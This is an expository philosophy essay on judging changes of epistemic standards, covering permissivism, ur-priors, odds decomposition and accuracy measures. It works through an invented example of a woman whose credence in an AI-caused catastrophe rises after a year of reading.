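# Whether a change of epistemic standards should be judged by the old standards or the new

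## What epistemic standards are and why a change of them is hard to judge

Epistemic standards are a person's way of getting from any body of evidence to beliefs. They include how likely she finds things before seeing any evidence, and her rules about what counts as evidence and how much weight to give it. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and rational belief, often ask what someone should believe given her evidence, and they usually take her standards for granted when they answer.

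People sometimes change their epistemic standards. A doctor who relied on her own experience with patients may come to rely on randomised trials. Someone who took scripture as evidence about the age of the earth may stop doing so. Such a change is harder to judge than an ordinary change of opinion. We judge an ordinary change by asking whether the evidence supports the new opinion, and the answer depends on how we weigh the evidence. If the way we weigh evidence has changed, the old and new standards may lead to opposite answers, and it is unclear which answer counts.

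### Credences, priors and evidential norms

A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Someone who is sure that a coin is fair has a credence of 0.5, or 50%, that it will land heads.

A prior is the credence that a person's standards would give her if she had no evidence. No adult is in that position, so a person's priors can't be found in a record of her past beliefs. Ye (2019), in *The Arbitrariness Objection Against Permissivism*, describes priors this way and uses them to represent a person's standards, because together they determine what she will think on any evidence she might get.

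An evidential norm is a rule about what counts as evidence and how much it counts. Ye gives the example of two detectives who are working on the same case, using witness statements and car traces. One gives the statements little weight and the traces a lot, because she knows she is good with traces and poor with witnesses. Her colleague does the reverse. They disagree about whether the suspect is guilty, although they have the same evidence.

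Bayesians hold that credences should obey the laws of probability, and that someone who learns E should move to the credence she already had conditional on E. For a Bayesian, a person's standards fit into a single prior P. Her credence in a hypothesis H on evidence E is

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E),

where P(E | H) is how likely she takes E to be if H is true. Evidential norms are in there too. Suppose that two people both start at 50%. The first thinks E three times as likely if H is true as if H is false, and moves to 75%. The second thinks that one would come across E just as often either way, and stays at 50%. For a Bayesian, that is all it means to say that E is no evidence about H.

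*Permission to Believe* (Schoenfield 2014) defines standards without the probabilities. A person's standards are "a function from bodies of evidence to doxastic states" (beliefs or credences), and she must take that function to be truth-conducive. Roughly, she is confident that forming opinions this way will give her high confidence in truths and low confidence in falsehoods. The function covers every claim and every possible body of evidence, and no one ever changes all of it in practice. Ye therefore divides it into local standards, each governing one claim or one kind of evidence, which a person can revise while leaving the rest unchanged.

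Under the clause about truth-conduciveness, a way of reasoning counts as a person's own standard only if she thinks it tends to lead to true beliefs. Ye mentions an alternative on which a standard is hers if she is disposed to reason that way, whatever she thinks of it. A gambler who keeps expecting red after a run of black, even though he knows better, has that standard only on the alternative definition.

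### A narrower meaning of the word

Some philosophers instead use "epistemic standards" to mean the weight a person gives to believing truths relative to not believing falsehoods. The idea comes from William James. As Horowitz explains in *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"*, someone who believed everything would achieve the first goal but fail at the second, and someone who believed nothing would do the opposite. Everyone else has to balance the two goals.

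How confident someone should be before she believes a claim depends on how much weight she gives to avoiding error. Suppose a true belief is worth 1, suspended judgment 0 and a false belief −w. If her credence in the claim is c, the expected value of believing it is c − (1 − c)w, which is more than 0 only when c is above w/(1 + w). If w is 1, she should believe whatever she finds more likely than not. If w is 4, because she minds error more, she should wait until her credence passes 80%. So two people can have the same evidence and the same credence of 70%, yet one will believe the claim while the other suspends judgment.

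That works for belief, but it is less clear that it works for credence. Horowitz discusses an example adapted from Thomas Kelly in which two people have the same evidence about an election and agree that it favours the Democrat. One cares more about believing truths and has a credence of 0.7 that the Democrat will win, while the other cares more about avoiding error and has a credence of 0.6. Kelly finds it plausible that both are reasonable, much as two people with different tastes can reasonably order different things at a diner, one fries and the other ice cream.

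Horowitz argues that the standard theory of accuracy does not allow this. The theory scores a credence by its distance from the truth and permits different scoring rules, some of which reward boldness more than others. But under every permitted rule, a person with coherent credences expects her own credence to score best. Someone at 0.6 who switches from a cautious rule to a bold one still expects 0.6 to score best, so the switch gives her no reason to change her credence. Horowitz considers revising the theory but thinks this would have significant drawbacks. She also considers reading James's two goals as features of a person's prior. On that reading, the narrow meaning of "standards" would no longer be an alternative to the wide one, since priors are already part of standards in Schoenfield's sense.

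Only the wide meaning raises the problem about change. A person who revises only how she weighs finding truth against avoiding error becomes bolder or more careful about when to commit herself, but she can still agree with her former self about how likely everything is.

### Does evidence ever permit more than one answer?

Philosophers disagree about whether two sets of standards can give different answers on the same evidence and both be rational. Uniqueness is the view that a body of evidence permits only one rational attitude to a claim. Permissivism denies this, holding that some evidence permits more than one. *Permissivism* (Smith 2023), a survey of the debate, notes that a permissivist can accept that there is only one rational credence about a fair coin, as long as some other evidence permits more than one rational attitude.

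Schoenfield's main example, which she takes from Gideon Rosen, is the disagreement among paleontologists about what killed the dinosaurs. It seems more likely that careful people can reach different conclusions from the same evidence than that most of these paleontologists are irrational. Alvin Goldman has pointed out that two people rarely share all their evidence, and one could use this to defend uniqueness by saying that the paleontologists disagree because their different lives have given them different evidence. Schoenfield replies that the evidence relevant to dinosaurs is in books and papers they can all read. If every stray experience counted, a philosopher who had visited more grocery stores in Ohio might have more relevant evidence about dinosaurs than a paleontologist, which is absurd.

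This seems a good reply to Goldman's point, but the example has another weakness. Smith reports Nathan Ballantyne's suggestion that readers who call such scientists rational may be judging the people, who sound thoughtful and competent, when what matters is whether each of their opinions is rational on this occasion. Examples alone will not settle whether those opinions are rational.

The stronger motive for permissivism is probably that uniqueness requires so much precision. If rational opinion comes in credences, uniqueness implies that for any evidence and any claim, there is one exact credence that everyone with that evidence ought to have. If it comes in outright beliefs, a defender of uniqueness has to say that believing all ravens are black becomes rational after seeing some exact number of black ravens, perhaps 28. Schoenfield doubts that the general principles of good reasoning could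 ever determine such a number.

The main motive for uniqueness is a worry about arbitrariness. If someone believes a claim but thinks that its denial would be just as rational on her evidence, it is unclear why she holds one and not the other. Roger White, whose 2005 paper began the current debate, compared her to someone who picks a belief by swallowing a pill at random. Other arguments are based on what rationality is good for. In *An Argument for Uniqueness About Evidential Support*, Dogramaci and Horowitz (2016) start from people's practice of calling one another's beliefs rational or irrational. On Smith's account of their argument, the practice is useful because it lets people rely on one another's testimony, and it does this best if all rational people follow the same rules. Permissivists also face a "value problem", because it is not obvious how several different credences could all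 be rational if rational credences are supposed to be the ones with the best expected accuracy. Ye tries to answer this problem on their behalf in *Permissivism, the Value of Rationality, and a Convergence-Theoretic Epistemology*.

Both views come in two versions. Under permissivism between persons, two paleontologists with the same evidence can rationally reach different conclusions. Under permissivism within one person, a single paleontologist could rationally reach either conclusion. Smith credits the labels to Kelly, and notes that most philosophers who believe in several rational approaches to evidence accept only the version between persons, on the grounds that each person has one set of standards, which gives her one answer. Kelly, in *Online Papers*, accordingly describes the thesis he rejects as one about the rational attitude "for any agent".

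Someone who has changed her standards cannot learn from any of these positions alone whether the change was rational. If uniqueness is true, at most one of her two answers is right, but she has to use some standards to work out which. Schoenfield makes this point against defenders of uniqueness, who she argues cannot show that their standards are the uniquely rational ones without relying on them. If permissivism is true only between persons, a person's standards allow her one answer at a time, and she complies with the standards she has both before and after the change. Ye observes that the question of arbitrariness then arises again, now about why she should have these standards and not the others.

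### Mara's case

Mara is an invented example of someone whose epistemic standards change. She used to judge whether advanced AI would cause a global catastrophe this century only by track records, such as how often new technologies had led to disaster and how earlier predictions of disaster had turned out. She gave no weight to arguments from mechanism, in which people infer what a system will probably do from how it works. On this basis, her credence in a catastrophe was 1%. After a year of reading about AI, she trusted arguments from mechanism as well as track records, and her credence was 40%.

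Part of the rise has an innocent explanation. The year's reading included some new facts of the kind that Mara had always accepted, and had she weighed everything by her old standards she would have gone up to 10%. Write C for the catastrophe, P for the prior that goes with her old standards and Q for the prior that goes with her new ones. Then

- P(C | her evidence before the year) = 0.01
- P(C | her evidence after the year) = 0.10
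- Q(C | her evidence after the year) = 0.40

The last two figures are based on the same evidence. If Horowitz is right about credences, a change in how much Mara minds error could not have produced the gap between them. Her standards in the wide sense have changed, including at least the local standard that governs arguments from mechanism.

To judge by a set of standards whether that change was rational, we ask whether someone who reasons by those standards would expect it to make Mara's beliefs more accurate. By her old standards, the change was a mistake, because she should be at 10% on this evidence and the arguments that took her further are not evidence. It was an improvement by her new standards, according to which she had been ignoring something important.

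The puzzle in general form is this:

1. A change of standards is rational only if it comes out well by some set of standards.
2. Judged by the old standards, the change is a mistake.
3. Judged by the new standards, the change is an improvement.
4. No neutral standards exist that could decide between the old and the new.
5. So the verdict must come from the old standards or from the new ones. If it always comes from the old, no such change is ever rational. If it always comes from the new, every completed change is rational.

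Neither outcome is easy to accept. If we judge the change by the old standards, a man who grew up trusting an oracle above everything else could never rationally stop if the oracle forbade it. If we judge by the new standards, a man who joins a cult and comes to trust only its leader has changed rationally as soon as his conversion is complete.

Premises 2 and 3 depend on immodesty. Standards are immodest if, judged by those same standards, they are the best guide to the truth. On Schoenfield's definition, holding standards already involves confidence in them, so Mara could hardly have completed the change without approving of it, and premise 3 needs little further argument. Smith is uneasy about views that require rational standards always to be immodest, because such views leave a person no room to question her own methods, and people can be as wrong about methods as about anything else.

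Ye's discussion of having a child helps explain premise 4. A woman who now values her career above family may know that she would value family more once she was a parent. Having a child is a bad plan by her present values but a wise one by her later values. Following Richard Pettigrew, Ye finds it unclear why her present values should decide. Ye thinks the same holds for beliefs when a person knows that both of her options are rational. If she objects that her future belief would be false, she is already assuming that her present belief is true. Beliefs do differ from values in that two opposite beliefs cannot both be true, whereas there may be more than one good way to value work and family. Ye accepts this but replies that it gives her no reason to think her present belief is the true one.

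Still, premise 4 looks the most open to challenge in a case like Mara's. Schoenfield holds that nobody can justify their way of weighing evidence independently of everything else they think. Ye answers that a local standard may get support from a person's other standards, which are not in question. Most of Mara's standards did not change during her year of reading, but they may or may not be enough to decide between 10% and 40%. One could judge her change by the old standards, the new ones, both or neither.

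## Telling a change of standards from a change of evidence

Only part of the rise in Mara's credence, from 1% to 40%, is hard to judge. To find that part, she can list everything she learned during the year, work out what credence all of it together would support under her old standards, and attribute only the difference between that credence and 40% to a change of standards.

Mara has to write the list in terms that both sets of standards accept. Titelbaum and Kopec argue in *When Rational Reasoners Reason Differently* that evidence often supports a claim only relative to a method of reasoning, so the same facts can count for a claim by one person's rational standards and against it by another's. If Mara writes down "strong reasons to expect a catastrophe", she has already used her new standards. She should write down which arguments she read and who made them, and leave out how good the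 arguments were.

### Mara's change in odds

It is easiest to separate the two parts in odds. The odds of a claim are a person's credence in it divided by her credence that it is false, so 1% is 1 to 99. When a Bayesian learns E, she multiplies her odds by how much more likely E is if the claim is true than if it is false:

odds after E = odds before E × P(E | C) / P(E | not C).

Titelbaum (2022), in *The Problem of the Priors and Alternatives to Bayesianism*, describes a medical test whose positive result multiplies the odds of a disease by 9. Someone who was at 50% before the result should go to 90%, while someone who started at 1 in 1,000 should still be below 1%.

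By Mara's old standards, the year's new evidence multiplies the odds of a catastrophe by 11. That raises her odds from 1:99 to 11:99, or 1:9, which is a probability of 10%. But she is at 40%, or odds of 6:9. The remaining factor of 6 comes from her new standards.

The evidence changed the odds more than the new standards did, even though it accounts for only 9 percentage points and the new standards for 30. Odds are the better guide here because equal steps in percentage points can require very different amounts of evidence. Going from 1% to 10% takes evidence that multiplies the odds by 11, whereas going from 31% to 40% takes evidence that multiplies them by only about 1.5.

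### Why evidence cannot change a prior

Scientists often use "prior" for the credence someone has just before an experiment. These priors change all the time, because each result sets the prior for the next experiment. Philosophers use "hypothetical priors" or "ur-priors" for a different kind, which represents a person's standards. Titelbaum defines those standards as independent of her evidence.

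If her ur-prior is P and she learns E₁ and later E₂, her credence in H is first P(H | E₁) and then P(H | E₁ and E₂). She conditions on more evidence the second time, but P has not changed. So someone who only updates on evidence will look as if she had one set of ur-priors all along. If Mara had only updated on evidence during the year, she would be at 10%.

Whether ur-priors can change depends on what they are. Meacham compares three answers in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*. They might be the credences a person started life with, which nothing later can alter. They might be any single function that gives her actual credences at each time when conditioned on her evidence at that time, and such a function is constant by definition. Or they might be her "evidential standards", a feature of her present state of mind, such as what she finds plausible apart from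 any evidence. Only evidential standards can change, and Meacham leaves open what rules, if any, govern such changes.

The definition in terms of a single function would hide what happened to Mara. If we know only that she went from 1% to 40%, we can fit both credences with one function, on which the year's evidence multiplies the odds by 66. To find out that her standards changed, we need to know what she would have made of that evidence at the start of the year, and we can't work that out from the two credences.

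### What the further factor can consist of

Mara might have a new prior for the catastrophe, meaning that she now finds it more plausible before looking at any evidence. Meacham describes a case in which only the prior changes. Two theories fit all the available evidence, but one is simpler and the other unifies more. Someone who comes to care more about unification will become more confident in the second theory without learning anything. Meacham thinks one could reasonably regard this change as rational, but not if uniqueness is true, because then only one way of weighing simplicity against unification would be correct.

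Or Mara might have a new rule about what counts as evidence, which is how her case was described. Either change could produce a factor of 6, so we can't tell from the number alone which one occurred. One way to find out is to ask her what she now thinks of her credence a year ago. Suppose she had not met any arguments from mechanism by then. If only her prior for the catastrophe has changed, she will think her odds should have been 6 to 99, or nearly 6%. If only her rule about evidence has changed, she will think 1% was right at the time and that what she read during the year multiplied the odds by 66.

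The two changes also have different effects later. Titelbaum imagines two investigators drawing balls from an urn, one expecting mostly white balls and the other mostly black. After two draws of each colour their opinions are closer together, because they agree about what each draw shows. If Mara differed from her former self only in her prior, shared evidence could bring their opinions together too. Evidence that multiplied the odds by 1,000 would put her former self at 99.1% and her at 99.9%. But if they differ about whether arguments from mechanism are evidence, each new one she finds convincing will increase the factor between their odds.

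A person's threshold for belief can change too, but that affects only what she calls a belief, so it cannot explain a rise in credence. Some changes of method are not changes of standards. Titelbaum and Kopec point out that two people can both add perfectly using different procedures. If Mara starts calculating in odds and gets the same answers, her standards haven't changed.

### Hypotheses she had never considered

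Sometimes a person changes her mind because she hears of a possibility that had not occurred to her. In an example of Meacham's, someone has a credence of 0.4 in one explanation and 0.6 in another, and then learns of a third that is just as attractive. Updating on evidence will not give the third any credence, because her first two credences already add up to 1. We could say she was wrong to overlook it, or that her standards have changed. We could also give her a separate rule for adding new possibilities.

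Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, proposes a rule of that kind. A person first extends her credences to the new possibilities, keeping those she already had, and then updates as usual. Suppose a patient has credences of 1/2 in disease A, 1/4 in B and 1/4 in C. His doctor tells him that C comes in two variants, which he didn't know, and that his tests rule out one. If he splits C evenly between the variants, he loses 1/8 of his total credence and scales up the rest, which gives him 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C. He still thinks A is twice as likely as B, as he should, because he has learned nothing that favours either over the other.

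But the rule does not tell him how to split C, so his credence in A could end up anywhere from 1/2 to 2/3. In a case like this, the old standards allow a range of credences, and only a credence outside that range clearly conflicts with them. The range can be very wide. If what someone learns is unrelated to every possibility she had distinguished, Piermont's rule lets her change her credences almost arbitrarily, as long as she does not raise any that were at zero.

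Suppose Mara reads about a danger from AI that she had never thought of and that could lead to a catastrophe. Under Piermont's rule, noticing this danger should not make her more confident of a catastrophe if doing so rules out no possibilities, because her 1% already covered catastrophes of any kind. The rule would be too strict for someone who reached 1% by adding up the dangers she could think of, since she has just learned that her list was incomplete. But Mara based her 1% on track records, which include disasters nobody foresaw, so she has less reason to raise it.

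A change of standards prompted by an unforeseen hypothesis differs from other changes because the old and new standards may not conflict. If Mara's old standards didn't cover a possibility, her current answer about it doesn't violate them.

### Mistakes in applying the old standards

Suppose a doctor uses the test that multiplies the odds by 9 on a patient who had a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the disease. She forgets how rare the disease is and concludes from a positive result that he is 90% likely to have it. When she notices her mistake, her credence falls below 1%. She has no new evidence, and her standards are the same as before, but she had applied them badly the first time.

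Meacham uses mistakes like this to argue that a person should not always update from her current credence, because then she would carry the mistake forward. She should instead reapply her standards to all her evidence. Mara should do the same before she attributes the whole factor of 6 to her new standards. If she had misread some of the track records, and by her old standards they multiplied the odds by 22, she should have been at odds of 2 to 9, or 18%. Her new standards would then account for a factor of only 3.

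A useful test of whether someone has corrected a mistake or changed her standards is whether her former self would have accepted the correction when someone pointed it out. The answer may depend on what makes a standard hers. When a gambler stops expecting red after a run of black, he is correcting a mistake if his standards are the methods he trusts, but changing his standards if they are just his dispositions. Meacham notes that if standards are just dispositions, with no further conditions, telling someone to follow her standards only tells her to believe what she is disposed to believe. For this test, it seems better to treat a person's standards as the methods she trusts.

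### Can we redescribe every change as evidence?

The main difficulty with the procedure is that one can always add to the list of what was learned. During the year Mara learned that arguments from mechanism struck her as strong (S). If S had a probability of 0.6 given that a catastrophe is coming and 0.1 given that it is not, then learning S would multiply the odds by 6 and take her from 10% to 40%, leaving no change of standards to explain.

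We can represent any move from one credence to another as updating on evidence, as long as neither credence is 0 or 1. For whole sets of credences, a known result gives the exact conditions under which this is possible. *Superconditioning* (Huttegger 2024) starts from this result, which goes back to work by Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. So we learn very little from the fact that a change can be described as a response to evidence.

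But if S is evidence for a catastrophe, its absence must be evidence against one. On the numbers above, when Mara's credence in a catastrophe was 10%, she should have thought there was a 15% chance that the arguments would strike her as strong. If they had not, she should have lowered her credence to about 4.7%. Her original 10% is the average of 40% and 4.7%, weighted by how likely each outcome was. Huttegger proves a general version of this requirement. A prior and a set of possible later credences fit into one model of updating only if they satisfy a form of the reflection principle, which says, roughly, that a person's present credences should be an average of those she might come to have.

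At the start of the year, Mara would not have agreed to lower her credence if the arguments seemed weak to her. Her old standards gave such arguments no weight, so by those standards S was equally likely whether or not a catastrophe was coming, and learning S should have left the odds unchanged. Anyone who says that S multiplies the odds by 6 is using her new standards to decide how much S counts.

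Sometimes S should count as evidence. Mara might have kept a record showing that arguments that impressed her usually turned out to be right. Her old standards were based entirely on track records, so S would have had some weight under them. In that case S belongs on the list from the beginning, and the 10% should already include it.

### Evidence she cannot name

Goldman's point that people rarely share all their evidence also applies to one person at two different times. Mara has spent another year using AI systems and talking to people about them, and she may have picked up evidence that she could not now describe. That evidence may explain the factor of 6.

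Schoenfield accepts that differences in evidence explain some disagreements, but she doubts that Goldman meant them to explain all disagreements. Her reply about grocery stores rests on our need to decide whom to trust, which we do partly by judging who has more relevant evidence. We could rarely make that judgment if any experience might be relevant. Likewise, if anything that happened to Mara might be the missing evidence behind her change of mind, we could never say that her standards had changed, even when they had.

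This reply is weaker for Mara than for the paleontologists, because a year of using AI systems has more to do with AI risk than grocery stores have to do with dinosaurs. Evidence she can't name may well explain part of the gap. But to explain all of it, that evidence would have to multiply the odds by 6 under her old standards. That is a lot to expect from impressions she can't describe, when everything she can name multiplied the odds by only 11. A factor of 1.5 is easier to believe, and it would leave a factor of 4 to be explained by her new standards.

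People also lose evidence. Meacham gives the example of someone who sees a fair coin land heads and later forgets the result. Her credence in heads should go from 1 back to about 0.5, although she has learned nothing new and her standards haven't changed. Mara's credence may likewise have risen because she forgot some failed predictions of disaster that used to keep it low. So she should list what she has forgotten, as far as she can recover it from old notes or other people, as well as what she has learned.

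### Remembering the old standards

The calculation depends on the figure of 10%, a credence Mara never had. She has to work it out afterwards by imagining how she used to reason, and she may misremember. She may recall her old standards as cruder than they were if she is pleased with the new ones, or as closer to the new ones if she would like to think of herself as consistent. Such errors change the factor left for the new standards, which is almost 13 if she thinks her old standards would have taken her to 5%, and less than 3 if she thinks they would have taken her to 20%.

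She would do better to rely on things she wrote before the year began, especially about arguments from mechanism in other fields, where she had less reason to favour one answer. She could also give her list to someone who still judges by track records alone and ask what credence that person reaches. If she can only narrow the old answer to between 5% and 20%, she should report that range. She can still conclude that her standards changed, because even 20% is well below 40%.

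## Measuring how far each set of standards favours itself

Given her present evidence, Mara's credence should be 10% by her old standards and 40% by her new ones. By either set, the other credence looks like a mistake. To say how bad the mistake is, we need a measure of accuracy, and we must decide which of the two credences to use in calculating expected accuracy.

### Methods that recommend themselves

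The idea of immodesty dates from Lewis's *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), which considers a person looking for an inductive method she can trust. For Lewis, an inductive method is a systematic way of letting evidence govern degrees of belief, which is close to what we are calling epistemic standards. She would like the most accurate method, but she has to use some inductive method to estimate which one that is, and different methods may give different answers. Lewis compares her to a shopper who is deciding which consumer magazine to trust and finds that each magazine has published its own ranking of the magazines.

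Lewis calls a method immodest if no rival is more accurate by the method's own estimates. Later authors usually require every rival to be less accurate by those estimates. Lewis argues that someone who trusts a method that fails his test should also trust its estimate that some rival is more accurate, and so should switch to that rival. If that one fails, she should switch again. She can stop only at an immodest method, so Lewis calls immodesty a necessary condition for stable trust.

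The test is easy to pass, however. Lewis borrows the example of a fortune-teller who checked whether her crystal ball was reliable by looking into it and seeing the answer "Yes". He concludes that immodest methods deserve more trust than the rest, but that we need other grounds for choosing among them.

How much the test helps depends on how many methods pass it. Lewis tried it on a family of methods devised by Rudolf Carnap, which make predictions as if the sample contained some number of imaginary members, divided equally among the possible kinds. Suppose swans can be white or black and we have seen one white swan. With two imaginary swans, one of each colour, the probability that the next swan is white is 2/3. Lewis measured accuracy by the average squared error and found that exactly one method in the family was immodest on any given sample. Unfortunately, when everything in the sample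 was of one kind, it was the method with no imaginary members, which makes it certain after a single white swan that the next will be white.

Lewis thought this conclusion absurd and blamed the measure of accuracy. It later turned out that every method in the family is immodest if we ignore the errors it would make in circumstances the evidence has already ruled out, so the test eliminates none of them.

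### How much accuracy Mara should expect to lose

The Brier loss of a credence is its squared distance from the truth, where the truth is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. So a credence of q has a loss of (1 − q)² if the claim is true and q² if it is false. Someone whose own credence is p gives these outcomes probabilities of p and 1 − p. The loss she expects from q is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

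When q equals p, (p − q)² is 0, so she expects a loss of p(1 − p) from her own credence. She expects an extra loss of (p − q)² from any other credence, so under this measure she always expects her own to do best.

By Mara's old standards, p is 0.1. She should expect a loss of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 from a credence of 10%, and of 0.09 + 0.3² = 0.18 from a credence of 40%. By her new standards, p is 0.4, and she should expect a loss of 0.24 from 40% and 0.33 from 10%. By either set of standards, the expected loss is 0.09 higher for the other set's credence.

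Brier loss is only one measure. Logarithmic loss, another common one, is −ln q if the claim is true and −ln(1 − q) if it is false. It gives these results:

| | Credence of 10% | Credence of 40% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Brier loss, old standards | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Expected Brier loss, new standards | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Expected logarithmic loss, old standards | 0.325 | 0.551 | 0.226 |
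| Expected logarithmic loss, new standards | 0.984 | 0.673 | 0.311 |

Each row compares the two credences from one point of view, and only the difference within a row measures the conflict. That 0.09 is less than 0.24 is therefore no reason to prefer the old standards. Someone at 10% expects a smaller loss from her own credence because she is more confident about what will happen. Someone who was certain would expect no loss at all, however wrong she was.

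An example about precautions shows why the two differences are equal under Brier loss. Suppose Mara can buy many precautions, each of which would prevent a harm she considers as likely as the catastrophe. A precaution is worth buying if its cost, as a fraction of the harm, is less than her credence in the harm. Whether she acts on 10% or 40% therefore matters only for precautions that cost between 10% and 40% of the harm. Suppose also that the costs are spread evenly over this range. By her old standards, someone who acts on 40% buys all of these precautions and wastes an average of 15% of the harm on each. By her new standards, someone who acts on 10% buys none of them and misses an average net benefit of 15% of the harm on each.

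Logarithmic loss is like a world with more very cheap and very expensive precautions. By the new standards, refusing the cheap ones is the worst part of acting on 10%, so the difference is larger when judged by those standards. The choice of measure matters even more for very small credences. If one person's credence is 1 in 100 and another's is 1 in 10,000, the difference in expected Brier loss is about 0.0001 by either credence, although one of them thinks the event 100 times as likely. The difference in expected logarithmic loss is about 0.036 by the higher credence and 0.009 by the lower. So if we used Brier loss alone for rare disasters, we might overlook large disagreements.

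So far the comparison covers one credence on one body of evidence, but standards also determine what to think on other evidence a person might have had. In 2006, Hilary Greaves and David Wallace extended the result by showing that, under measures like these, someone with a given prior expects to do best if she plans to update that prior on whatever she learns. For each thing she might learn, she expects the credence her prior gives on that evidence to do better than any other. Her overall expectation is an average over these cases, so a plan that does best in each case also does best overall. By her old standards, Mara should therefore expect to lose accuracy if she replaces them with any standards that would sometimes give a different answer.

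### The choice of measure

The result holds only for strictly proper measures, under which everyone with coherent credences expects her own to score better than any alternative. Brier loss and logarithmic loss are strictly proper, but the plain distance between a credence and the truth is not. Under plain distance, someone at 40% expects a loss of 0.48 from her own credence, 0.42 from a credence of 10%, and 0.40 from a credence of 0. By Mara's new standards, the old answer would then look more accurate than the new one, and certainty that no catastrophe is coming would look even more accurate.

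Most people would say that something is wrong with plain distance rather than that Mara should become certain, and James Joyce has given an argument for this. Someone who knows that a biased coin lands heads 40% of the time, and knows nothing else about the next toss, should be 40% confident of heads. Any coherent credence could be the right one for a person who knew the chances, so a measure should not rule it out on every possible body of evidence. This argument seems persuasive to us, but it makes immodesty partly a requirement we place on measures, so we can't treat it as a surprising discovery about people's standards.

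Horowitz (2026) reports in *Guesswork* that Patrick Maher and Allan Gibbard have both argued that strictly proper measures represent a kind of value that goes well beyond accuracy. Gibbard connected these measures with how useful credences are in guiding action, as in the example of precautions.

Horowitz suggests an account without such measures, on which credences are accurate to the extent that they license true guesses. When someone has to choose between two claims and wants only to choose a true one, their credences license them to choose whichever they find more likely. The choice counts for or against their accuracy only if exactly one of the claims is true. Horowitz argues that the account can explain immodesty, which she treats as a test of it.

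In Mara's case, she should guess that there won't be a catastrophe whether she puts its probability at 10% or 40%. But suppose she had to choose between "there will be a catastrophe" and "this lottery ticket, which has a 25% chance, will win". At 10% she should choose the ticket, and at 40% the catastrophe. The choice matters only if exactly one of these happens. By her old standards, the chance that only the ticket wins is 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, and the chance that only the catastrophe happens is 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075, so the ticket is three times as likely to be the true guess. By her new standards, the chances are 0.15 and 0.30, so the catastrophe is twice as likely. The conflict therefore doesn't depend on choosing a scoring formula.

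Measuring how far a set of standards favours itself requires credences that are precise enough to compare. In *Are You Now, Or Have You Ever Been, An Impermissivist?* (Horowitz, Dogramaci and Schoenfield 2023), a written conversation between a permissivist and two opponents, Schoenfield points out that nobody has an exact credence about whether it will rain in Honolulu a hundred years from now. A range, such as 0.4 to 0.7, might represent someone's attitude better. Given some plausible constraints on measures of accuracy, a person with such an attitude will regard at least one other attitude as no less accurate than her own, so a vague attitude can't be immodest in the strict sense.

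Mara's old standards may well be vague in this way. But if they allow any credence from 5% to 20%, each credence in that range still has a lower expected loss than 40% does when we calculate the expectation using that credence. The difference in Brier loss is 0.04 if we use 20% and about 0.12 if we use 5%. The old standards would then not pick out a single best credence, but they would still count against 40%.

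### When the disagreement is about the cost of error

Two people can disagree about whether to believe a claim even when they agree on how likely it is. In the earlier example, both people have a credence of 70%, but one is bold (w = 1) and the other is cautious (w = 4), where w is how bad each considers a false belief to be. Only the bold one is above her threshold for belief. Believing the claim has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 by her values and 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5 by her cautious friend's, so each thinks the other is making a bad choice.

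More data about accuracy won't settle which value of w is right. Suppose they check ten claims of this kind and find that seven were true, as both expected. The bold person, who believed all ten, scores 7 − 3 = 4 by her own value of w and 7 − 12 = −5 by her friend's. They still disagree about whether believing all ten was worth the three errors. New evidence about a particular claim may lead them to agree on it, because both should believe it at a credence of 0.9, but they will disagree again about the next claim at 0.7.

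Mara and her former self disagree about how often claims with this kind of support turn out to be true. Her old standards imply about one in ten, and her new standards about four in ten. Evidence about accuracy could in principle bear on this disagreement, even if catastrophes are too rare for her to check the rate directly.

Looking only at what Mara believes could also hide her change. Pettigrew (2021), in *How permissive is rationality?*, gives a version of the threshold that includes disbelief, and credits it to Kenny Easwaran and Kevin Dorst. If w is 4, she should disbelieve a claim below 20%, suspend judgment between 20% and 80%, and believe it above 80%. Mara would then have moved from disbelieving in a catastrophe at 10% to suspending judgment at 40%. If w is 1, she should disbelieve in one at both credences, so her beliefs would not show that her credence had quadrupled.

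Pettigrew agrees with Horowitz that the value someone places on avoiding error cannot change which credence she expects to do best. But he thinks it may affect which prior she chooses. Before she has a prior, she has no probabilities for calculating expected losses, so he uses a rule from the economist Leonid Hurwicz that depends only on the best and worst outcomes. If she gives the best outcome no more weight than the worst, she should start at 50%. If she gives the best outcome a weight of 0.6, she should start at either 60% or 40%, and with a weight of 0.9, at either 90% or 10%.

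If this is right, a change in how someone feels about the risk of error could lead her to different standards in the wide sense. But it wouldn't fully explain them, because any weight that permits a prior of 10% also permits 90%. Something else has to explain why she expects the claim to be false rather than true. Once she has chosen a prior, she will still expect the credences that follow from it to do best.

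### What self-endorsement rules out

Immodesty does rule out some credences. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.1 in a catastrophe and 0.6 in there being none, which add up to only 0.7. Raising them to 0.25 and 0.75 would reduce her total Brier loss on the two claims whatever happened, from 1.17 to 1.125 if there is a catastrophe and from 0.17 to 0.125 if there is not. Pettigrew describes a general result, going back to work by Leonard Savage, that under strictly proper measures every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that does better whatever happens, and no coherent set has such an alternative.

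Any coherent set of standards, though, will endorse itself. Someone who reasons by counter-induction expects every pattern to break, so the more often the sun has risen, the more confident he is that it won't rise tomorrow. If we point out that his method has failed every day so far, he can reply that this is why it should work next time. By his own standards, he should expect his method to succeed and ours to fail.

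Pettigrew compares immodesty to arrogance, which we may excuse in people who are very good at what they do but which is just another fault in everyone else. He thinks the real advantage of coherent credences is that no alternative beats them in every case. This seems right to us, and it shows that Mara learns little by finding that she approves of her new standards, since she would have approved of almost any standards she ended up with. She learned just as little from approving of her old standards when she held them.

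Schoenfield nevertheless uses self-endorsement to explain why a permissivist can have a reason to keep her present view. Ye objects that this reasoning is circular if the permissivist has just learned that a rival standard is equally rational. Her belief that her own standard is the better guide to truth depends on that same standard, so she can rely on the belief only if it is still rational for her to hold the standard, which is what she was trying to show. Schoenfield admits the circularity but thinks we must tolerate it, because otherwise nobody could rationally hold any standards.

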